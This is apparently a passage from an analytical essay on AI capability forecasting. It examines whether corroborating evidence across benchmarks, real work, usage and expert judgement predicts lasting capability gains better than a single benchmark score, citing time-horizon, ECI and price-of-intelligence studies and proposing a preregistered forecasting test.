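| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 72.7% | 74.1% |
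| LifeSciBench | Life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% |

An analyst who looked only at the last three rows could conclude that Astra was hardly better than Sol. Even within coding, the size of Astra's lead depended on the test. Astra led Sol by 20.6 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and by 1.4 on DeepSWE. In the version of Artificial Analysis's coding index that OpenAI quoted on 3 September, Astra led by about two points. In an update six days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the lead at seven.

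AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, was an even narrower case. In March 2016, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. It could only play Go, so no test in another field could have confirmed the gain. The match was good evidence by itself, because Lee chose his moves during play and had every reason to look for a weakness, which he found in the fourth game, the only one he won.

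A rule that accepts a gain only when every field improves would have rejected AlphaGo, and would reject most gains like it. Suppose a model has really improved at mathematics, and its score in each of five other fields has an independent 50% chance of rising. All five would rise only 3% of the time, so the rule would reject the gain in mathematics 97% of the time. The rule could also accept an artifact, for example if the same grader marked all six tests and preferred the new model's style.

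The rule fails because a gain in mathematics is not the same as a gain in general ability. Confirming a gain in mathematics requires different measures of mathematics, such as hidden problems, open problems and experts' judgements of the proofs. Results in chemistry or software are necessary only for confirming a gain in general ability. They can still help when the evidence in mathematics is weak, since a model that has improved elsewhere is somewhat more likely to have improved in mathematics too. Once a model has proved several important open problems, an unchanged chemistry score is little reason to doubt its gain in mathematics, but it is a good reason not to expect the same improvement in a chemistry laboratory.

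## Does corroboration predict lasting capability better than a single benchmark?

The gains in cybersecurity and mathematics were easy to recognize once the evidence was available, but a forecaster has to judge much earlier, often within weeks of a release. Checking other evidence is worth the trouble only if it leads to better forecasts than those based on the size of the jump on one benchmark.

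We could test whether corroboration predicts lasting capability better than a single benchmark by comparing two forecasters, Ann and Ben, on every model that sets a record on a well-known benchmark. Ann sees only how far the score rose, while Ben sees only which other source families rose soon afterwards. Each estimates the probability that the gain will be durable, meaning that it will persist on tests written after the release and in use outside tests. If corroboration is the better predictor, Ben's probabilities will be more accurate than Ann's.

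No published study seems to have scored forecasts in this way. The closest studies test whether many benchmark scores together predict the result of another test better than one score does, which is an easier question.

### Predicting the time horizon

Ho and colleagues tried to predict METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, from their combined capability score. They took the models that had both figures, used a random 60% of them to fit a line, and kept the other 40% to check it. The line was

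time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

where C is the model's capability. For GPT-4, with a capability of 1.60, the formula gives 3.8 minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) lists its horizon as 4 minutes. For GPT-5, at 2.65, the formula gives about three hours.

Ho and colleagues then made the same prediction using single benchmarks. R² is the share of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon that a prediction accounts for. A value of 1 is perfect, and a value below 0 is worse than guessing the average for every model.

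| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Combined score | 0.85 |
| FrontierMath | 0.97 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.75 |
| Median of 18 single benchmarks | 0.62 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Below 0 |
| LiveBench | Below 0 |

The combined score did better than a typical benchmark, as a supporter of corroboration would hope, but the comparison is uneven. Ho and colleagues left out 20 of the 38 benchmarks because each had fewer than five models in common with METR's data. Six of the other 18 beat the combined score, but each had at most 13 models, about half as many as the combined score. FrontierMath had about ten, which leaves only about four for checking the fitted line, and almost any R² is possible with four points. A fairer comparison would test every predictor on the same models.

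The wide range of release dates also makes the task easier than it looks, and it affects correlations between benchmarks in a similar way. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* lists the time horizon and FrontierMath as two of the measures affected. The random split makes the task easier too, because a line fitted to models from 2023 and 2025 can easily estimate the result of one from 2024, while a forecaster never has the later models.

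The time horizon isn't a very independent outcome either. METR calculates it from success rates on a fixed set of software tasks, using the same family of statistical methods as the capability score. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* describes METR's method as a standard test-scoring method with one addition, the time people need for each task. If the capability score predicts the time horizon well, that therefore shows that two benchmark-based measures agree.

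### A forecast made in advance

A statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch AI made a prediction of this kind in spring 2026. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, the consultant took values from Anthropic's published chart of its own version of the ECI, which adds internal benchmarks, and fitted a line to the models that METR had already measured. The fit had an R² above 0.99 for the usual time horizon. The line predicted that Claude Mythos Preview would have a horizon of 40.3 hours at 50% success and 5.5 hours at 80% success.

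METR could say only that the 50% horizon was above 16 hours, because very few of its tasks take longer than that and the longest takes 30 hours. It estimated the 80% horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so the forecast was 77% too high despite a close fit to past models.

The miss may reflect a difference between model versions rather than a flaw in the index. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* points out that METR had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, while Anthropic's index value was for the version it launched. The AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the two versions on some cybersecurity tests. Anthropic also recalculated its index with 11 evaluations instead of 25, which lowered the prediction for the same launched version from 5.5 hours to 4.6. Anyone who records a forecast for later scoring should specify the versions of both the model and the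 index.

The time horizon has since become a poor target for forecasts. METR's *February 2026 progress report* acknowledged that even its expanded set of tasks was nearly saturated, and Epoch AI wrote in August that the measure had saturated. Understanding AI reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so forecasts of 6 and 60 hours would both have fallen inside it.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster doesn't take the estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, but notes that the model solved 14 of 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and that examples from outside METR's tasks pointed the same way. Analysts usually practise corroboration like this. To find out whether it works, they would have to assign probabilities to such judgements and score them later.

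### Predicting harder tests from easier ones

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, came closer to a proper forecasting test. They reduced the standard benchmark scores of 77 open models to three components, which accounted for about 97% of the variation. The components roughly represented general ability, reasoning and programming. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating these components to the weaker models' scores on a harder task, and used it to predict the stronger models' scores.

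The method worked on tasks that other researchers had called "emergent", such as unscrambling words, where scores stay near zero or chance and then rise steeply. It also accurately predicted GPT-4's results on two tests of models as agents, using only scores from models weaker than GPT-3.5.

In May 2024, Ruan and colleagues published their formulas and promised to test them on future models, so nobody could have adjusted them to fit those models. By September they had tested the formulas on 20 new models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and the predictions for the emergent tasks held up.

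Their study doesn't settle whether corroboration predicts lasting capability better than a single benchmark. The components predicted better than model size or training compute, but the researchers did not compare them with the best single benchmark. The predicted tasks were also existing public tests. If a developer's training data included many such tests, leaked answers could have raised both the scores used to make the predictions and the scores being predicted.

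### One index or several factors

A gain on a test of paid work is better corroboration of a gain on a knowledge test if the two tests measure different things. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, checked whether they do, using Artificial Analysis's leaderboard from 6 July 2026. It covered 421 configurations, counting one model at two reasoning settings as two, but only 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Zhu classed four benchmarks as economic because they imitate paid work or the use of tools: GDPval, a version of Terminal-Bench, and two tests in which a model serves simulated customers. The other eight covered knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions.

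In Zhu's first analysis, the strongest factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and it followed release date fairly closely (R² of 0.505). After Zhu removed the time trend from every benchmark, the strongest factor's share fell by 14.9 points to 59.6%. The 95% interval runs from a drop of 32.7 points to a rise of 5.3, so it includes no change. Zhu had decided beforehand that a drop of at least 15 points would support the hypothesis, and so reported that the test had failed.

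The economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. Zhu had chosen to keep a factor only if it was stronger than one that random numbers would produce in a table of the same size. The second factor scored 0.91 on the usual measure of strength, below the 1.57 that random numbers reach one time in 20. Adjusting for release date gave the same result.

Zhu then hid one economic benchmark at a time and used the other eleven benchmarks to predict scores on it, only for models that had been left out of the fitting.

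| Information used | R² on the hidden economic benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Release date and scale | 0.459 |
| Average of the other benchmarks | 0.771 |
| Three factors from the other benchmarks | 0.808 |

A plain average already predicted most of the variation. Three factors removed about 16% of the remaining error, and the interval for this improvement excludes zero. They also improved predictions for seven of the eight other benchmarks, so the extra information was not specific to paid work.

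The small advantage depends on the statistical method. These figures come from predicting with a weighted sum of the inputs. When Zhu used methods based on decision trees, which split the models into groups by a series of cut-offs, the three factors did worse than the average on all four economic benchmarks. The weighted sum deserves more trust, because the tree methods were less accurate and 96 cases is a small sample for them. But the advantage is still a weak basis for a general rule, since it reverses under another reasonable method.

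The two tests can disagree because they set different standards. Suppose two models have the same average score, but one is better at tool-use tasks. Its results on three tool-use benchmarks will help predict its result on a fourth. Across 96 configurations, such differences may be reliable enough to improve predictions but too small to count as a separate factor, so a benchmark can add useful information without measuring a separate ability.

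Neither test uses an outcome measured outside the benchmarks. One organization ran all twelve benchmarks in the same harness. The hidden benchmark was left out of Zhu's statistics, but developers could still have trained towards all twelve, and the resulting scores would have counted as capability in both tests. The eleven predictors also included the other three economic benchmarks, and Zhu notes that hiding all four at once would be a stricter test.

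Llama 4 Maverick and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had some of the largest errors, with both scoring well below what was predicted on GDPval. Maverick's shortfall fits its poor record with paying customers. But outside evidence like this is needed because the leaderboard alone can't show whether a model's other scores were inflated or the model was just weaker at the work GDPval tests.

### Why a stable ranking does not protect a growth rate

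To extend a trend, a forecaster needs to know how much better one model is than another, not just which is better. Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) measures how much this matters for one rate, the yearly fall in the price of a given level of capability. Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale based on 4,605 benchmark scores. Ten older benchmarks with scores from both early and recent models linked the scale across time.

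Six of those ten behaved differently for models from different years, even after Zhu allowed for overall capability. Contamination would produce this pattern, though models from different years differ in other ways too. When Zhu rebuilt the scale without the six, the ranking of 496 models hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.998), but the fall in prices slowed. The three rows use different ways of handling uncertainty in the capability estimates:

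| Treatment of uncertainty | Yearly price fall, all ten benchmarks | Without the six suspect ones |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 59% | 32% |
| Correct for it | 53% | 30% |
| Draw many plausible values (chosen in advance) | 40% | 29% |

The first two changes are 0.51 and 0.40 log points a year in Zhu's units. The change in the last row is 0.17, and its interval includes zero, so the method Zhu chose in advance does not establish a slowdown. Zhu doesn't know which treatment is correct.

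This can happen without any change in rank. In an invented example, three models cost $1, $2 and $4 and have capabilities of 1, 2 and 3, so the price doubles with each point. Removing some benchmarks changes the capabilities to 1, 3 and 5. The order is the same, but the price now doubles every two points, so each point is worth less. If next year's models offer one more point at the same price, the implied saving is smaller. In Zhu's data, removing the six benchmarks roughly halved the extra price that went with extra capability.

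The average capability of the models on sale rose almost equally with the six benchmarks (1.48 standard deviations) and without them (1.55), so Zhu's result is not evidence that contamination had inflated the growth of capability itself. It shows that a rate based on the distances between models can change even when the rank correlation is 0.998.

Zhang and colleagues estimated how quickly newer models erode demand for an existing one, and their estimate changed by only about 3% when they replaced their capability scale with the ECI. The change was small even though the two scales had a rank correlation of 0.97, lower than in Zhu's case. The leading models improved more slowly on the ECI, but demand responded more strongly to each unit of it, and these differences nearly cancelled. The two scales use different benchmarks but could still contain similar artifacts, since Zhang and colleagues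 did not remove suspect tests.

METR's estimated growth rate also stayed the same when its tasks changed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a new set of 228 tasks, up from 170, including 31 that take eight hours or more, up from 14. Estimates for individual models changed, mainly because of the new tasks, but the long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days. This was partly because METR reused the old estimates for the three earliest models.

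*WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a separate set of machine-learning tasks, reports that time horizons double about every five months, between METR's long-run figure of seven months and the four months that METR researchers had found for the period since 2024. But it puts GPT-4's horizon at 24 minutes, six times METR's estimate. The two sources support a claim about how fast horizons grow much better than a claim about how long a given model's horizon is.

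For the most recent models, even METR's growth rate depends on choices in the analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a statistical mistake whose correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. A correction like this leaves the models' ranking unchanged but lowers the estimated growth rate.

Small errors in a growth rate become large when a forecaster extrapolates from it. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it observed that a 5-point gain came with roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the index would rise by 28 points in two years, which corresponds to 5.6 doublings, or a 49-fold increase. If a quarter of that rise came from newly leaked answers that don't help on METR's tasks, the real gain would be 21 points, which corresponds to 4.2 doublings, or an 18-fold increase. The models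 could rank in the same order in both cases.

The rate of progress can change even if it has been measured perfectly. The ECI's rise of 14 points a year began only when reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Epoch AI puts the rate for models without that kind of reasoning at 6 points a year. Ho and colleagues found that a line extended from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's capabilities. Corroboration could have confirmed every gain up to that date without showing that progress was about to speed up.

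Sources can also agree that a rate has changed but disagree about when and by how much. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a 90% acceleration in the ECI from April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in the time horizon from October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* uses four measures and calls for more measures from outside programming and mathematics. A forecaster can be fairly confident that progress on such tests sped up in 2024, but a forecast for 2028 would differ greatly depending on whether it assumed 40% or 90%.

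### How to run the missing test

A direct test would begin with a list of benchmarks and a rule for what counts as a record jump, both published before the first release they cover. Every qualifying release would enter the test, including those that seem unimportant. For each one, the organizers would check the other source families by fixed rules, such as these:

| Source family | What counts as a rise | When to check |
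|---|---|---|
| Other benchmarks | Beats its predecessor on a private test in the same field | 1 month |
| Real work | Professionals prefer its work without knowing which model produced it | 1 month |
| Expert judgement | Specialists raise their odds of a real gain after using it on their own problems | 1 month |
| Usage and revenue | Customers who tried it in that field keep paying for it | 3 months |
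| Productivity | People with the new model finish more than people with the old one | 6 months |

Each entry would be "rose", "did not rise" or "not measured". People test famous models more, so if the organizers relied on other people's published results, those models would seem better corroborated just because they were famous. To avoid this, the organizers would need the money to run the same checks on every release.

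Ann and Ben would both forecast after one month, so that Ben couldn't win just by waiting longer, and Ben would forecast again after three and six months. A third forecaster should see both kinds of evidence, because corroboration might predict no better than a large jump and still improve a forecast based on the jump. A fourth should use only the past rate of durable gains. If 60% of earlier gains lasted and the rate stays the same, always forecasting 60% earns an average Brier score of 0.24, and a method that can't beat that is useless. The test should also include the combined index, which costs much less than Ben's checks.

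The outcome must be measured with evidence that none of the forecasters used. A year after the release, the organizers would give the model and its predecessor new questions from the same field, using the same harness. Suppose the old model scored 40% on the original benchmark and the new one 60%, a gain of 0.81 on the logistic scale used for the ECI. If they score 20% and 31% on the new questions, the gain is 0.59, so about 72% of the original gain has lasted. Tests differ in how sharply they separate models, so the organizers would need results from several older models to put the two tests on the same scale. They would also repeat the blind comparison on new professional work, to cover use outside tests.

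The definition should apply to the model that made the jump. If that model fails the new test and its successor passes six months later, the successor's gain is a separate case. The organizers would also have to test the predecessor before its developer withdraws it.

Hindsight can enter through small decisions about dates, thresholds and exclusions. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu ended the main period in July 2026 after looking at the August data, which came from a different source. With August included, the pre-chosen method gives a yearly fall of 0.73 log points instead of 0.51. Zhu had a good reason for the change, disclosed it and reported both figures. But the test loses much of its value if researchers can make such decisions after seeing which forecaster is ahead. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu saved the analysis plan 59 minutes before capturing the data, but the proof is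 a timestamp from Zhu's own computer system, which is less convincing than a public registry entry.

Sample size is the hardest problem. If 80% of corroborated gains last, compared with 60% of the rest, the organizers would need about 80 releases of each kind, or 160 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Releases aren't independent, because developers copy one another's methods and the same new benchmark may be used to evaluate many models at once. If releases come in groups of three whose outcomes correlate at 0.5, each group counts as 1.5 independent cases, and the organizers would need about 320 releases. Major releases are too rare to reach that number soon.

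The organizers could get more information from each release by scoring the share of the gain that lasted instead of a yes or no. They could also follow several fields per release, as long as they treat results from one model as related. Comparing Ann's and Ben's errors on the same release would remove some of the noise, since both would find the same cases hard. Even so, after the first few years the organizers might be able to tell only whether corroboration has a very large advantage.

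### What the earlier cases can illustrate

The table applies the idea to five cases from earlier sections. It is only an illustration, because the outcomes were known when the cases were chosen.

| Case | Headline result | Other evidence | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Second on Chatbot Arena | Released version ranked 32nd | Customers left at high rates |
| Soofi S | Large gain on GPQA Diamond | Other benchmarks rose | Test questions found in its training data |
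| ARC-AGI models of early 2026 | 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 | 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3 | Much higher scores from later models |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First to take over a small test network | Another company's model soon did the same | Later models took over a harder network |
| GPT-6 Astra in mathematics | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | New results about prime numbers | Proofs of open Erdős problems |

Ben would probably have judged Maverick and Astra correctly. He would have misjudged Soofi S if he had counted each benchmark as a separate source, but not if he had required a rise in a second source family. The ARC-AGI case depends on the definition of durability. The models of early 2026 failed the new test, so their gain doesn't count as durable under the rule above, regardless of how their successors did. The later evidence for Mythos Preview also comes from other models, so it is better evidence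 of a gain across the field than of a durable gain in that model.

AlphaGo would be even harder to classify, because its classification depends on whether a match against a live opponent counts as outside evidence. The organizers would have to settle such questions before the first release. There are only five cases, so replacing two with leaks like the one behind Soofi S could make corroboration look useless.
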